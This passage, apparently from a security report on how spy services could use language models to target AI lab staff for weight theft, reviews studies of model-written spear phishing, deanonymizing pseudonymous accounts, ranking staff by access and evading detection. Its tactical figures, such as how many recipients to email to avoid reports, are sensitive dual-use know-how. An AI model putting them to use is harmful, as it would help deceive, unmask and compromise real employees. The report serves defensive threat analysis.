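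### Linking people to teams and vendors

Once the service has profiles, it can look for connections between them. A model can extract the co-authors, past employers and products mentioned in every profile, and an ordinary database can then show which people have any in common, so an analyst doesn't have to reread old files whenever a new name turns up. The profiles by Heiding et al.'s agent already included a list of the target's colleagues.

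The earlier invented example of Mara, the storage engineer, shows how this could work. The service starts with the lab's latest technical report, which credits her teammate Idris but not her. A public code repository shows that Mara reviewed some of Idris's changes, so the model lists them as probable teammates. A search for Mara's name also returns pages about a chemist in another country. The model discards them because the chemist was teaching there while Mara was working at the lab.

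The service can also infer who the lab's vendors are. Mara once spoke at an event for customers of Pellworth, a small company that sells monitoring software, and a Pellworth employee has publicly thanked Idris for reporting a bug. Together, these two pages make it likely that the lab is a Pellworth customer, though neither proves it. The service can now approach Mara posing as Pellworth, approach Idris posing as Mara, or try to break into Pellworth.

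Any of these links could be out of date. Idris may have moved to another team in the spring, or the lab may have dropped Pellworth after a trial, and a message based on either mistake would look odd to the recipient. None of these studies measured how often models correctly link lab staff to vendors. Links are probably wrong more often than single facts, because each link depends on several facts. If two independent facts are each 90 percent likely to be right, a link that needs both is 81 percent likely to be right.

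### Identifying staff who post anonymously

Some lab staff also post under pseudonyms, perhaps on Reddit or Hacker News, a discussion site popular with programmers. They may write more frankly there about their employer, their money worries or their plans to leave, which would help a spy choose a pretext. Until recently, linking such an account to a real name could take a skilled investigator hours.

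*Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (Lermen, Paleka and colleagues, 2026) describes a test on 338 Hacker News users who had linked to their own LinkedIn profiles. The researchers removed the links and other direct identifiers, then gave an agent a description of each person based on their posts. The agent named 226 correctly (67 percent) and 25 wrongly, at $1 to $4 per person. It gave no name for nearly all the others.

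A spy with a staff list would work in the opposite direction, from a known employee to an unknown account. Lermen and colleagues tested this with 987 LinkedIn profiles and about 89,000 Hacker News accounts. A model summarised each account, and a program picked the 100 summaries most similar to each LinkedIn profile. Two more models chose the best match and gave it a confidence score. When the researchers set the confidence threshold so that 99 percent of the matches were right, the system found 45 percent of the accounts. An older method that compared attributes such as employers and programming languages found 0.1 percent.

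These results probably overstate the danger to a careful employee. The people in both tests had openly linked their accounts to their names, so they had little reason to hide clues in their posts. Every LinkedIn profile in the second test also had a matching account, but many lab employees have none.

Suppose 100 of a lab's 1,000 employees have a pseudonymous account on some site. A system finds 50 of these accounts, picks the wrong account for 5 of the other 50 employees, and assigns an account to 18 (2 percent) of the 900 employees who have none. It produces 73 matches, and 50 of them are right. An attacker can avoid many of these mistakes by accepting only the most confident matches. Lermen and colleagues estimated from a test on Reddit accounts that their system would find about 9 percent of the real matches, and that 90 percent of its answers would be correct, even if only one account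 in 10,000 had a match.

Lermen and colleagues also tried their agent on interviews about scientists' use of AI, which Anthropic had published after removing some identifying details. The agent appeared to identify 9 of 33 scientists correctly and 2 wrongly, though the researchers had no definitive list of names to check against. They warn that hostile groups could use such methods to find important employees and build relationships with them online.

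A model may recognise an author from a single text without searching the web. In *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author*, Iyyer (2026) tested this on about 15,000 anonymous peer reviews written in 2020 for ICML, a leading machine-learning conference. Claude Fable 5.2 named the right author for 55 percent of the reviews, which had never been public. It also gave the right username for 69 percent of comments by Reddit users with more than 500 posts in the past year, though a username may not reveal the person's real name.

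Language models differ widely in how well they identify anonymous reviewers. 一水 (2026), in *审稿人匿名的时代结束了！Claude一句话就能找出谁是谁*, reports that Gemini 4 Argon identified 37.7 percent of the reviewers and GPT-6.1 Sol identified 22.3 percent. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, the only Chinese model of the five tested, identified 5.4 percent. A service that avoided American models to leave no logs with their makers might therefore lose much of its ability to identify people.

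Accuracy also depends on how much of the author's writing was in the model's training data. This puts well-known researchers at the greatest risk, since they have published the most. An infrastructure engineer like Mara, who has written little in public, is much harder to recognise, even though she may have more access to the weights.

### Ranking people by access

An analyst who ranks a lab's staff by access relies on experience of how similar companies work. A model can apply the same reasoning to thousands of profiles, using job titles, credits in technical reports and public code. But public sources rarely show who can open the weight files, who holds the encryption keys or who approves access requests, so the model has to guess from the kind of work people do.

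Even a poor ranking can help the service. Suppose, as an invented example, that 60 of a lab's 3,000 employees can reach the weights, and that a model produces a shortlist of 300 employees that includes 30 of them. Nine out of ten people on the shortlist lack access. But if the service approaches 20 people from the shortlist, there is a nearly 90 percent chance that at least one has access, compared with about a third if it picks 20 employees at random. A person with access may still not fall for the approach.

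The ranking is likely to miss some people entirely. The legal and operations staff with "break glass" access, whom RAND considered easier targets, rarely write papers or public code, so a model that relies on these sources would rank them near the bottom. IT support staff and contractors may leave equally few traces. In the invented example, Idris ranks first because the technical report credits him, but he can only use the model through a restricted interface. Mara ranks lower, although she runs the storage. A technician at Pellworth who has a permanent login to the lab's servers is not on the list.

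The service can correct some of these mistakes once it controls any ordinary staff account, because the lab's internal directory and chat history may show who works on which team now and whom people ask for access to the weights.

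## Do messages written by models fool more people?

Models can write phishing messages that fool more people than ordinary phishing does. In the largest experiment with tailored phishing, emails that models wrote for individual employees got about 1.8 times as many clicks as generic emails sent to similar people. It is less clear how models compare with skilled human writers. One experiment found no difference, and another found that a human did more than twice as well.

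These experiments measure the click rate, the share of recipients who open the link in a test message. They don't measure how many accounts an attacker could take over, because after clicking, Mara in the earlier example would usually still have to type in her password or approve a login.

### Do models write as well as people?

The best-known results come from *Evaluating large language models' ability to automate spear phishing* (Heiding, Lermen and colleagues, 2026), the journal version of their 2024 paper on the same experiment. The researchers recruited 101 volunteers around universities and randomly assigned them to four groups. The first group received spam like that in the researchers' own inboxes, and the second received an email written by human experts. For the third, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from 2024, wrote each person an email based on an automatically compiled profile, and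 nobody checked the email before it was sent. The fourth group's emails came from the same system, but two of the researchers could correct the profile or the text before the emails were sent.

Czybik and colleagues ran their much larger experiment on the German university's 7,741 employees as part of regular security training. Small models on the researchers' own hardware wrote most of the tailored emails. A senior researcher wrote another 100 by hand, spending five minutes reading about each person and two minutes writing. Everyone else received one of two generic emails, one written by a model and one the researchers had adapted from an earlier training exercise.

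| Experiment | Type of email | Clicks | Click rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heiding and colleagues, volunteers | Ordinary spam | 3 of 26 | 12% |
| | Written by human experts | 13 of 24 | 54% |
| | Tailored by a model | 14 of 26 | 54% |
| | Tailored by a model, with human help | 14 of 25 | 56% |
| Czybik and colleagues, employees | Generic, written by a model | 65 of 1,735 | 3.7% |
| | Generic, written by hand | 79 of 1,918 | 4.1% |
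| | Tailored by models | 330 of 3,177 | 10.4% |
| | Tailored by hand | 24 of 99 | 24.2% |

In the table, the counts for volunteers are calculated from the published percentages, and the rates for employees are clicks divided by emails delivered. Czybik and colleagues report 10.0 percent for the model-tailored emails because, for those, they divided by emails sent.

The first experiment had about 25 people in each group, so it could detect only a very large difference between the model and the experts. Its results are compatible with either being better by more than 25 percentage points. The identical click rates of 54 percent are also partly luck. A formatting error changed the link in 11 of the 24 expert emails, and 72 percent of the people who received those emails clicked, compared with 38 percent (5 of 13) of those who received the other expert emails. That gap may be chance, but without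 the error the experts might well have done worse than the model.

Heiding and colleagues explained in 2024 that the experts wrote a single email about research jobs, broad enough to suit students of any subject, and sent it to the whole group. People clicked on it about as often as they clicked on the two model groups' emails, which were based on individual research. The click rates were similar even though, among people who answered questions afterwards, about 40 percent in the model groups said that personal details had increased their trust, compared with about 20 percent in the expert group. An attacker who knows what a group of people wants may therefore not need to know much about each of them.

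Employees clicked more often on the human-written emails, whose true click rate, allowing for chance, probably lies between 17 and 33 percent, well above the models' 10 percent. The researcher who wrote them used the same kind of information and the same invented senders as the models, so the higher rate probably came from making better use of them. Czybik and colleagues treat the human result as an upper bound for stronger models, but it reflects only seven minutes' work by one person. A better model might exceed it, and so might an intelligence officer who spent a week on one target.

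Models seem to have been catching up with human experts. *Devising and Detecting Phishing Emails Using Large Language Models* (2024), an earlier experiment with 112 people, found click rates of 43 to 81 percent when people combined a GPT model with a method that human experts use. According to Czybik and colleagues' summary, the model alone reached at most 44 percent and the human method up to 79 percent. Human skill made a large difference in that experiment, but in the later one human corrections raised the rate only from 54 to 56 percent, a difference that could be due to chance. Heiding and colleagues also judged that 71 percent of their newer model-written emails needed no changes, against 25 percent of those from 2023. They were grading their own system, and the two experiments used different recipients, so this is weak evidence of how fast models improved.

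Larger tests of untailored emails had similar results. Czybik and colleagues cite one by Weinz and colleagues, with 36,699 participants across several organisations, in which click rates passed 30 percent, particularly at smaller companies. Emails written by models sometimes did better than traditional ones. In another test, with 9,129 participants at a university, Bethany and colleagues studied lateral phishing, where the message seems to come from a colleague, as it would if an intruder controlled that colleague's account. The model's messages could match those written by people.

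### Why did volunteers click so much more than employees?

The volunteers were five times as likely as the employees to click on an email that a model had tailored to them. Several differences between the experiments could explain this, and nobody has varied them one at a time.

The most obvious difference is what people expected. The volunteers had signed up for a study and agreed to receive targeted marketing emails in return for a $5 gift card or donation, so an email from a stranger about their research was roughly what they had been told to expect. The employees had not volunteered, and a week before the first test email, the university warned them that a phishing exercise was coming and told them to delete anything suspicious without clicking. Many had also been through one of two similar exercises in 2024. Czybik and colleagues cite an earlier field experiment by Baillon and colleagues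 in which people who had received no warning clicked more often.

The models differed too. Czybik and colleagues used their own hardware to run models with 3 billion to 14 billion weights, which is small by commercial standards. They got noticeably better profiles from ChatGPT in a small side trial. Pourabbas Vafa and colleagues found a similar gap when they had models grade about 18,000 generated emails. The grading models rated the sender credible in 78 to 88 percent of emails from three commercial models, but in 57 to 59 percent of emails from two models that anyone can download.

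Chance cannot explain the whole gap. Because there were only 26 volunteers, their true click rate could be anywhere from about 35 to 71 percent, but even 35 percent is more than three times the employees' rate.

Email filters cannot explain it either, because they would have pushed the results the other way. The university exempted the researchers' server from its spam filter, so employees saw messages that a filter might have stopped. The exemption may not have mattered much, because the university's commercial filter and threat-detection system flagged only one of the 3,949 emails the researchers tested on them. A real campaign would be easier to stop once defenders noticed it, since the emails reused the same few invented senders.

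A rough calculation can separate the effect of the setting from that of the model. The volunteers clicked about twice as often as the employees on emails written by people (54 against 24 percent) and on untailored emails (12 percent against 6 percent for employees with comparable public profiles). Neither comparison involves the models that wrote the tailored emails. If the setting doubles the click rate, a factor of about 2.5 remains of the fivefold gap, and the stronger model is the most likely explanation for most of that. The emails also differed in other ways, so the estimate is only good enough to suggest that both causes matter.

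The results from employees are the better guide for a lab, because the employees were at work, had received training and had no reason to welcome mail from strangers. However, the 54 percent figure has spread much further. *SoK* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2025), a review of research on phishing written by models, repeats an industry claim that AI-enabled phishing operations achieved click rates of up to 54 percent, compared with about 12 percent for traditional campaigns. Those numbers match the experiment with 101 volunteers and almost certainly come from it rather than from real attacks.

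The volunteers' click rate may also be too low, because some of them may never have seen the email. Only 60 of the 101 were active, which the researchers defined as clicking or claiming the gift card within a week. But 44 of those 60 counted as active because they had clicked, so dividing the clicks by the number of active people would exaggerate the danger.

### Does tailoring almost triple the click rate?

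Czybik and colleagues say that spear phishing with models "almost triples the click rate" of generic phishing. They got the exact figure, 2.74, by comparing all tailored emails, including the 99 handwritten ones that arrived, with all generic emails. Without the handwritten emails, the ratio is 2.6.

A bigger problem is that the tailored and generic emails went to different kinds of people. The researchers could tailor an email only if a web search had found something about the recipient. All 3,731 employees without public information therefore received generic emails, and they account for 85 percent of the generic emails that arrived. They clicked on 3.6 percent of these emails, while employees with public information clicked on 5.9 percent of the generic emails they received. So part of the apparent benefit of tailoring comes from the recipients, who were more likely to click even on generic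 emails. The difference may arise because employees without public information were more likely to have left the university, as the delivery rates mentioned earlier suggest.

A fair comparison includes only people with public information. The experiment allows this because the researchers randomly chose 600 of them to receive generic emails and published the results in an appendix. They also split everyone with public information into three groups by the length of the profile the models had compiled of each person.

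| Length of profile | Tailored by models | Generic | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 136 of 1,073 (12.7%) | 10 of 183 (5.5%) | 2.3 |
| Medium | 128 of 1,062 (12.1%) | 12 of 181 (6.6%) | 1.8 |
| Long | 66 of 1,042 (6.3%) | 10 of 183 (5.5%) | 1.2 |
| All three groups | 330 of 3,177 (10.4%) | 32 of 547 (5.9%) | 1.8 |

On this comparison, tailoring multiplies the click rate by about 1.8. There were only 32 clicks on generic emails, so the true multiple could plausibly be between 1.25 and 2.5. Tailoring very probably raises the click rate, but by less than "almost triples" suggests.

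The answer also depends on which generic email the tailored ones are compared with. Tailored emails did 2.1 times as well as the handwritten generic email, but only 1.5 times as well as the generic email written by a model. The second comparison may be fairer, because the handwritten email closely resembled those in earlier training exercises and some employees may have recognised it. But the model-written generic email came from GPT-4o, a stronger model than the ones that wrote the tailored emails, and the researchers had picked it from three drafts. The generic emails got only 18 clicks and 14 clicks, too few to show which ratio is more accurate.

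If an attacker emailed 100 employees about whom public information was available, tailoring the emails would raise the expected number of clicks from about six to about ten. The extra clicks would be worth having when each email costs a few cents, though most employees would still not click.

### Why did the longest profiles lead to the fewest clicks?

In this experiment, the people with the longest profiles clicked about half as often as the others, and tailored emails did almost no better than generic ones. This is surprising, because one would expect a model that knows more about someone to write a more convincing email.

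These people might be more careful, but the generic emails give little support to that idea. People with long profiles clicked on those emails about as often as people with short profiles. However, each group clicked only about ten times, which is too few to rule out a moderate difference.

Czybik and colleagues blame the models. In their account, a model with only a few facts repeats them, which keeps the email short and concrete. A model with many facts paraphrases, drops details and drifts off the subject, so the recipient finds less that feels personal. They support this with three measurements of how words carried over from one stage to the next:

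- **From web pages to profile.** Profiles in the long group shared much less of their vocabulary with the text they came from than profiles in the short group did.
- **From profile to email.** The typical email repeated 17 percent of the words in a long profile, against 18 percent for short and medium ones.
- **Main subject.** In 70 percent of the emails based on long profiles, the most frequent words had little or no overlap with those of the profile. The figure was 65 percent for short profiles and 62 percent for medium ones.

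Only the first of these differences is large, and it concerns the profile, which the recipient never sees. The second may even be evidence against the account. Seventeen percent of a long profile is more words than 18 percent of a short one, so the emails to the long-profile group probably repeated more details in total. The account is plausible, but these measurements do little to explain why the click rate halved.

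Another explanation is that the pretexts were a poor fit for these people. At a university, the people with the most public information are often established researchers, who are regularly invited to conferences and collaborations. The models mostly wrote such invitations, which an experienced professor may delete out of habit, while a technician or a new doctoral student might be curious. The generic emails were about a staff survey and a file-sharing password, so they don't provide a test of this explanation. Nobody has tested it, but it would also apply to well-known researchers at an AI lab.

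Either way, the finding is weak evidence that a large public profile protects anyone. It comes from small models that used five web pages and a narrow range of pretexts. A stronger model, or an analyst who told the model which two facts to use, could avoid the problem. Heiding and colleagues' system wrote from detailed profiles and did well, although they did not compare results for people with long and short profiles.

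### Which details make a message convincing?

The kind of detail in a phishing email may matter more than the amount. *Engineered Persuasion* (Francia, Hansen and colleagues, September 2026) tested this in a survey of 180 working adults in the United States. Each participant supplied facts about their job, and GPT-4o used them to write eight simulated phishing emails, two at each of four levels of personalization. Emails at the first level mentioned only the workplace. The second level added the person's name and job title, the third their responsibilities, and the fourth the first name of a colleague and a project they shared. For each email, participants rated how convincing it was and chose whether they would open the link, investigate, delete it or report it.

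| Information in the email | Convincingness, out of 100 | Would open the link |
|---|---|---|
| Workplace | 56.6 | 31.9% |
| Name and job title added | 59.5 | 36.4% |
| Responsibilities added | 60.7 | 36.3% |
| Colleague and shared project added | 64.3 | 43.0% |

Across the 1,436 ratings, each further level raised the odds of choosing the link by 28 percent. Odds are the ratio of people who would click to people who would not, so this does not mean 28 percent more clicks. The share choosing the link rose by 11 percentage points from the first level to the last. The 28 percent figure also assumes that each step has the same effect, but only the fourth level differed reliably from the first.

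The jump seems to come from mentioning the colleague. At the fourth level, 300 of the 358 emails came from an invented person who mentioned the real colleague, and participants would have opened 47 percent of them. The published totals imply that they would have opened only about 12 of the other 58, or 21 percent. GPT-4o determined which emails mentioned the colleague, so the two sets may differ in other ways. Still, the result is unsurprising, since a shared acquaintance is a common reason to trust a stranger.

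Wrong details made people suspicious. One participant doubted an email that mentioned lesson plans, because the job didn't involve any, and another doubted one that referred to a team that did not exist. Of the comments on how well an email fitted the person's work, two-thirds cited a good fit as a reason to believe it and one-third cited a poor fit as a reason to doubt it. Even correct details could fail to convince people if they came through an unexpected channel. Of 62 comments on the use of email, 58 were negative, often because a colleague would have called or used the company's chat system instead.

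The participants had supplied accurate facts themselves, but an attacker would have to rely on automated profiles and links, which contain the mistakes described earlier. For Mara, an email that correctly mentions Idris and a project they share would be much more dangerous than one that only gets her job title right.

People who have no way to check the details are easier to convince. Pourabbas Vafa and colleagues showed 70 people both harmless emails and spear-phishing emails. Half saw phishing that models had written using strangers' Instagram posts, and half saw real phishing that people had reported. On a suspiciousness scale of one to five, participants rated the models' phishing at 2.75 and the real phishing at 4.44. They found the models' emails slightly less suspicious than the harmless ones, which came from the archives of Enron, an energy company that collapsed in 2001. But none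 of the participants was the intended target, so they would not have known if an email invented a friend or a trip. The experiment shows that models write more plausibly than the average phisher, but this matters less when the recipient knows the facts.

Francia and colleagues also found that, among people who would not have clicked, the share who would have reported the email fell from 37 percent at the first level to 28 percent at the fourth, while the share who would have deleted it rose from 14 to 20 percent. This could matter a great deal to a lab, because one report can alert the security team to a campaign before another employee falls for it, whereas deleting the email alerts nobody. However, the participants knew that every email was fake, and their survey answers may differ from what they would do at work.

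### What has nobody measured?

No published experiment has sent model-written phishing to the staff of a frontier lab. Lab employees may be better than most people at spotting model-written text, but that doesn't mean they can spot a deception, especially now that many honest emails are also written with AI. There is also little reason to think that particular groups are safe. Francia and colleagues found no reliable effect of age, gender, previous exposure to phishing or confidence in detecting it. More than a quarter of Heiding and colleagues' volunteers worked in technology or computer science, but the researchers did not report their click rates separately.

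None of the experiments described here used a model from 2026. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o both date from 2024, and the small models that wrote to the German employees were weaker still. These results probably understate what current models can do, but by how much is unknown, because writing quality may no longer be what limits the click rate. A perfectly written email still fails if the recipient is on holiday, isn't interested in the subject or never opens links from strangers.

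The experiments also tested single emails that already contained a link. TA419, the group that impersonated an Anthropic employee, sent a harmless first message and followed up only with people who replied. A model could keep up hundreds of such conversations at once, adjusting each to the answers it received. Chen and colleagues list studies that automate attacks over several turns. But measuring how many real employees such an email conversation deceives would require misleading people for days or weeks, which is much harder to justify ethically than sending one test message.

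The most important gap in the evidence is how often a click leads to a compromised account. Of the 56 studies that Chen and colleagues reviewed, most judged whether a model's output looked like convincing phishing, and fewer measured whether anyone clicked, disclosed information or paid. In the German experiment, anyone who clicked went straight to a page explaining the exercise, so nobody knows how many would have typed in a password, though some would surely have stopped. In Francia and colleagues' survey, three-quarters of participants' comments on what an email asked them to do were negative, and requests for passwords were a common reason for suspicion.

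To work out whether phishing is profitable, Heiding and colleagues needed to know how often a click leads to a payoff. They found no credible estimate, so they used marketing figures, which show that between 0.6 and 7.9 percent of visits to a company's website lead to a sale, depending on the industry. The highest figure is 13 times the lowest, and that uncertainty is far larger than the difference between a tailored email and a generic one. Shoppers' behavior is also a poor guide to how engineers respond to a fake login page.

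## Does a larger workforce make a lab easier to penetrate?

A larger workforce makes a lab easier to penetrate, but the risk grows more slowly than the headcount. A lab with a thousand employees is already almost certain to have someone who clicks on a phishing link, so hiring four thousand more barely raises that probability. Size matters more at the later steps, where each click has only a small chance of giving an intruder anything useful. Size also helps defenders, because each extra person who receives a deceptive message might report it.

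### How likely is it that somebody clicks?

Suppose an attacker writes to n people, and each of them clicks with probability p, independently of the others. The chance that nobody clicks is (1 − p)ⁿ, so the chance of at least one click is:

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

The German university experiment by Czybik and colleagues gives rounded values for p of 4 percent for generic emails, 10 percent for emails tailored by models and 24 percent for emails tailored by hand.

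| People contacted | Generic (4%) | Tailored by a model (10%) | Tailored by hand (24%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4% | 10% | 24% |
| 10 | 34% | 65% | 94% |
| 100 | 98% | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% |
| 1,000 | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% |

In a large workforce, someone is likely to click whether a person or a model writes the emails. For a 95 percent chance of at least one click, an attacker needs to reach 74 people with the generic email, 29 with the model's emails or 11 with the handwritten ones.

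The quality of the writing matters when only a few people are worth deceiving, such as the ten engineers who run a lab's storage. A patient human writer did better than the automation in this experiment, which used small models. The table also makes the models look slightly better than they were, because it understates the generic click rate. On a like-for-like comparison, that rate was nearer 6 percent, which gives a 46 percent chance of at least one click among ten people, rather than 34 percent.

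Other organisations record much lower click rates. *2026 Verizon DBIR*, Ucar's summary of Verizon's yearly report on data breaches, gives a median of 1.4 percent for simulated phishing emails. Ucar runs a company that sells phishing training. At 1.4 percent, the chance that at least one of ten people clicks falls to 13 percent, but for a thousand people it is still over 99.9 percent.

### How often does a click lead anywhere?

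A click helps an intruder only if it gives them an account or device that gets them closer to the weights. If a fraction q of clicks do, the chance of at least one useful foothold is 1 − (1 − pq)ⁿ.

Nobody has measured q as a whole, but one experiment measured part of it. *Phishing in Organizations* (Lain, Kostiainen and Čapkun, 2021) describes a 15-month study at a company of more than 56,000 people in logistics, finance, transport and IT. The company sent eight simulated phishing emails to each of 14,733 employees. After 73 percent of the clicks, the employee did something dangerous, such as submitting a password or enabling macros (small programs inside a document).

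The true figure is probably lower. Three of the eight emails carried attachments, and for those the company could count only the people who enabled macros. It also didn't check whether the passwords were real. Even so, most people who click on a convincing link seem to go on to enter a password. The attack is more likely to fail afterwards, when the attacker has to get past a second login check, which some forms of authentication make very hard, and then find something useful in the account.

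Suppose, for illustration, that one click in a hundred gives a useful foothold.

| People contacted | Generic (4%) | Tailored by a model (10%) | Tailored by hand (24%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.4% | 1% | 2.4% |
| 1,000 | 33% | 63% | 91% |
| 5,000 | 86% | 99% | Over 99.9% |

If strong defences cut q to one in 10,000, the chance of success at a 5,000-person lab falls to about 5 percent with the model's emails and 2 percent with generic ones. At such low odds, workforce size and email quality both matter, because doubling the number of recipients or the click rate almost doubles the chance of success.

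Employees are not all equally useful to an attacker. In *Security, Cyber-crime and Scale*, a Microsoft Research paper on the economics of online crime, Herley (2016) calculates how hard it is to find good targets in a large group. Let d be the share of people worth attacking, and T the share of attacks that must hit such a person for the attacks to be profitable. When d is small, the share of worthwhile people the attacker selects must be roughly T/d times the share of other people they select by mistake.

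In the hypothetical lab from the discussion of rankings, 60 of 3,000 employees could access the weights, so d is 2 percent. If the spy service wants one approach in ten to reach someone with access, the required ratio, T/d, is 5. The model's shortlist of 300 just meets this, because it included half of the people with access and about 9 percent of the rest, a ratio of 5.4. Criminals on the open internet face a much harder problem. In one of Herley's examples, one person in 100,000 is worth attacking, and the required ratio is 10,000.

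If the lab doubled its staff but still gave only 60 people access, the required ratio would rise to 10. About one person in twenty on a shortlist made with the same ranking method would have access, rather than one in ten. Hiring a large sales team can therefore make the people with access harder to find. The new staff still add risk, because an intruder can start from a salesperson's account and use the internal directory to find the engineers.

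### What does it cost to write to everyone?

Czybik and colleagues estimated that 4,010 tailored emails cost about $120, including $100 to rent one graphics processor for 50 hours and $20 for web searches. About three-fifths of the computing time went on reading web pages and compiling profiles. Writing the emails is even cheaper, at $0.002 to $0.004 each according to Pourabbas Vafa and colleagues.

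Emails to 5,000 people would cost about $150 at roughly three cents each. The human writer, who took seven minutes per person, would need about 580 hours to write that many.

That is a large relative saving, but 580 hours is not much work for a state. RAND's OC4 attacker has 100 specialists, who could finish it in under six hours each. At $34.55 an hour, the average American wage that Heiding and colleagues used in their calculations, the labour would cost about $20,000, or 0.2 percent of that attacker's $10 million budget. Heiding and colleagues' more careful manual method took 34 minutes per person, which would come to about 2,800 hours and $98,000, still only 1 percent of the budget.

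For criminals, the cost of the same labour can determine whether phishing is profitable. Heiding and colleagues assumed that each successful deception earns $136 and, in their middle case, that 2.35 percent of clicks end in a payment. With a click rate of 54 percent, an email earns about $1.73 on average. The human expert loses money, because half an hour of work at the average Russian wage costs $2.74. The automated system makes a profit, because it costs about 14 cents per target, including a minute of human time.

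The system cost an estimated $16,120 to build, so it would break even after targeting about 10,200 people. That number could range from 2,900 to 54,000, depending on how often a click leads to a payment.

The result changes if the prize is larger. If a successful deception were worth $1 million, the human expert's email would earn about $12,700 on average, and the $2.74 in wages would be negligible. Heiding and colleagues make this kind of exception for single, valuable targets such as John Podesta, chairman of Hillary Clinton's 2016 presidential campaign, whom Russian hackers phished for political rather than financial reasons.

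### Does writing to more people raise the risk of exposure?

A wider campaign also reaches more people who might raise the alarm. In the experiment by Lain and colleagues, employees had a reporting button in their email program and used it to report about 9 percent of the simulated phishing emails. Those who used computers for varied office work reported 22 percent. About a tenth of the reports arrived within five minutes of the email, and 30 to 40 percent within half an hour. Lain and colleagues estimated that a campaign against 100 employees would produce 8 to 25 reports, very probably including one in the first five minutes.

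If each of n recipients reports the message with probability r, the chance of at least one report is 1 − (1 − r)ⁿ. A spy wants at least one click and no reports. If each recipient clicks with probability p and nobody both clicks and reports, the chance of that outcome is (1 − r)ⁿ − (1 − r − p)ⁿ. The table uses a reporting rate of 10 percent.

| People contacted | At least one report | A click and no report, tailored by a model | A click and no report, tailored by hand |
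|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% | 24% |
| 4 | 34% | 25% | 47% |
| 7 | 52% | 27% | 42% |
| 20 | 88% | 11% | 12% |
| 100 | Over 99.9% | Under 0.1% | Under 0.1% |

For an attacker who has to stay hidden, emailing more people at first raises the chance of getting in undetected, then lowers it. With more convincing emails, that chance peaks at a higher level and with fewer recipients. The two known phishing campaigns against people in AI each had fewer than ten recipients, which fits this pattern, although the spies may have been interested in only a few people.

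The reporting rates come from generic phishing, and a lab's staff may behave differently. Lain and colleagues were unsure whether their results would apply to software companies. People may also report tailored messages less often, as the survey by Francia and colleagues suggested. But if a lab's engineers report as often as the company's office workers, attackers would find it harder to stay undetected than the table indicates.

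A report is most valuable when it leads the security team to the other messages in the same campaign. In the last five months of the experiment, employees made 918 reports of real phishing. The company searched for similar emails and found 252 large campaigns comprising 28,830 emails, about 31 for each report. According to *EPhishCADE* (2025), most methods for grouping phishing emails into campaigns compare features such as subject, text, sender, attachments and links.

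This kind of search works less well when every message is different. Suppose an attacker emails 100 people, and ten click while ten others report the email. If the emails are identical, the first report lets the security team delete the rest and find out who clicked. If the emails have nothing in common, the ten reports reveal only the emails that were reported, and the team can't use them to find the ten people who clicked.

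Heiding and colleagues argue that unique messages make filters that look for known malicious content obsolete, but a campaign with unique wording can still leave common traces. The emails from Czybik and colleagues, for example, shared a few invented senders that a filter could have caught. Other methods group the fake websites rather than the emails. A good security team would also worry about ten strange messages in one morning, even if no two were alike. An attacker can remove some of these traces by automating the creation of senders and websites as well, as the Russian-linked group GTG-20006 did with its web domains. Nobody has published a measurement of how much harder that makes detection.

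### When do people not act independently?

All of these formulas assume that recipients click independently, but one event can decide the outcome for everyone. Once OpenAI's filters had stopped SweetSpecter's emails, for example, the number of employees who might have clicked made no difference. If a filter has a 50 percent chance of blocking a whole campaign, the chance of a click cannot exceed 50 percent, even with 5,000 recipients. A pretext can also fail for everyone if it names a supplier that the lab dropped last year.

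Some people are also much easier to deceive than others, so repeated phishing of the same workforce reaches fewer new victims than the formula predicts. The employees studied by Lain and colleagues clicked on 5.67 percent of emails. If they had all been equally likely to click on each of the eight emails, 37 percent would have clicked at least once, or 35 percent after allowing for the warnings that the company showed to two-thirds of them. The actual figure was 32 percent, because some people clicked repeatedly.

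Reporting was even more concentrated, with only 29 percent of employees ever reporting an email. An attacker who happened to contact a team where nobody reports emails could get much further than the table implies. But one alert engineer could protect a whole team by posting a warning in its chat.

Compromising one employee can also make later attacks easier. If someone falls for the first email, the attacker can send the next one from their real account, which gives colleagues far more reason to trust it. An attacker who contacts many people is therefore partly looking for one account that makes the others vulnerable.

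### Has labour ever held states back?

The case for expecting a large change starts with the distinction between scalable and non-scalable attacks in Cormac Herley's 2010 paper, *The Plight of the Targeted Attacker in a World of Scale*. In a scalable attack, such as spam, doubling the number of targets adds very little to the cost. In a non-scalable attack, the cost grows in proportion to the number of targets, because each one takes work. Threatpost's *The Economics of Targeted Attacks* quotes Herley as saying that in scalable attacks "you attack everyone as often as possible". Attackers who have to work on each victim can't do this, so they choose the few people worth the most and ignore almost everyone else.

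*Where Do All the Attacks Go?* (2011) argues that knowing the name of someone's dog may occasionally get an attacker into their bank account, but that finding out a million dogs' names costs far more than the information is worth.

Herley classed spear phishing as non-scalable in 2016, but language models have undermined that classification. Heiding and colleagues estimated that building their system cost $16,120. Adding three cents per email, it costs about $16,270 to write to 5,000 people and $16,420 to write to 10,000. In *Spear Phishing with Large Language Models*, Hazell (2023) used GPT models to write a different email for each of more than 600 British members of parliament, without sending them, and argued that criminals could now afford to target many more people, not just the most valuable ones. *LLMs unlock new paths to monetizing exploits* (2025) judged that its own AI-driven attacks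 were probably still too expensive to be profitable, but expected that to change soon because models are getting cheaper relative to human labor.

The counterargument is that all of this applies only to attackers who need to make a profit, as Herley says explicitly. In his model, an attack makes sense only if the average gain exceeds the cost, and that condition stops mattering if the gain is unlimited or the cost is zero. A frontier model's weights are worth so much more than a few weeks of an officer's time that the condition hardly restrains a state. A well-funded service could always research the right ten people and write to them by hand. On this view, AI mostly helps weaker attackers catch up. Anthropic similarly says that AI has "collapsed the labor and tooling gap" between state operations and individuals.

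For a single round of emails to a single lab, the opposing case is stronger. Labour starts to matter in broader or longer operations. Suppose a service wants current profiles and pretexts for 5,000 lab employees and for 50 people at each of 200 suppliers. Redoing these every month at 34 minutes per target would take 102,000 hours a year, the work of about 51 full-time workers. At the four cents per target that Heiding and colleagues paid, it would cost $7,200 a year.

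Conversations add to the workload, because somebody has to answer each reply promptly, in character and often in another language. Even with more money, an intelligence service can't quickly hire officers who have security clearance, write natural English or Japanese, and understand machine learning well enough to discuss it with a researcher. Its existing officers are also needed for operations against other targets.

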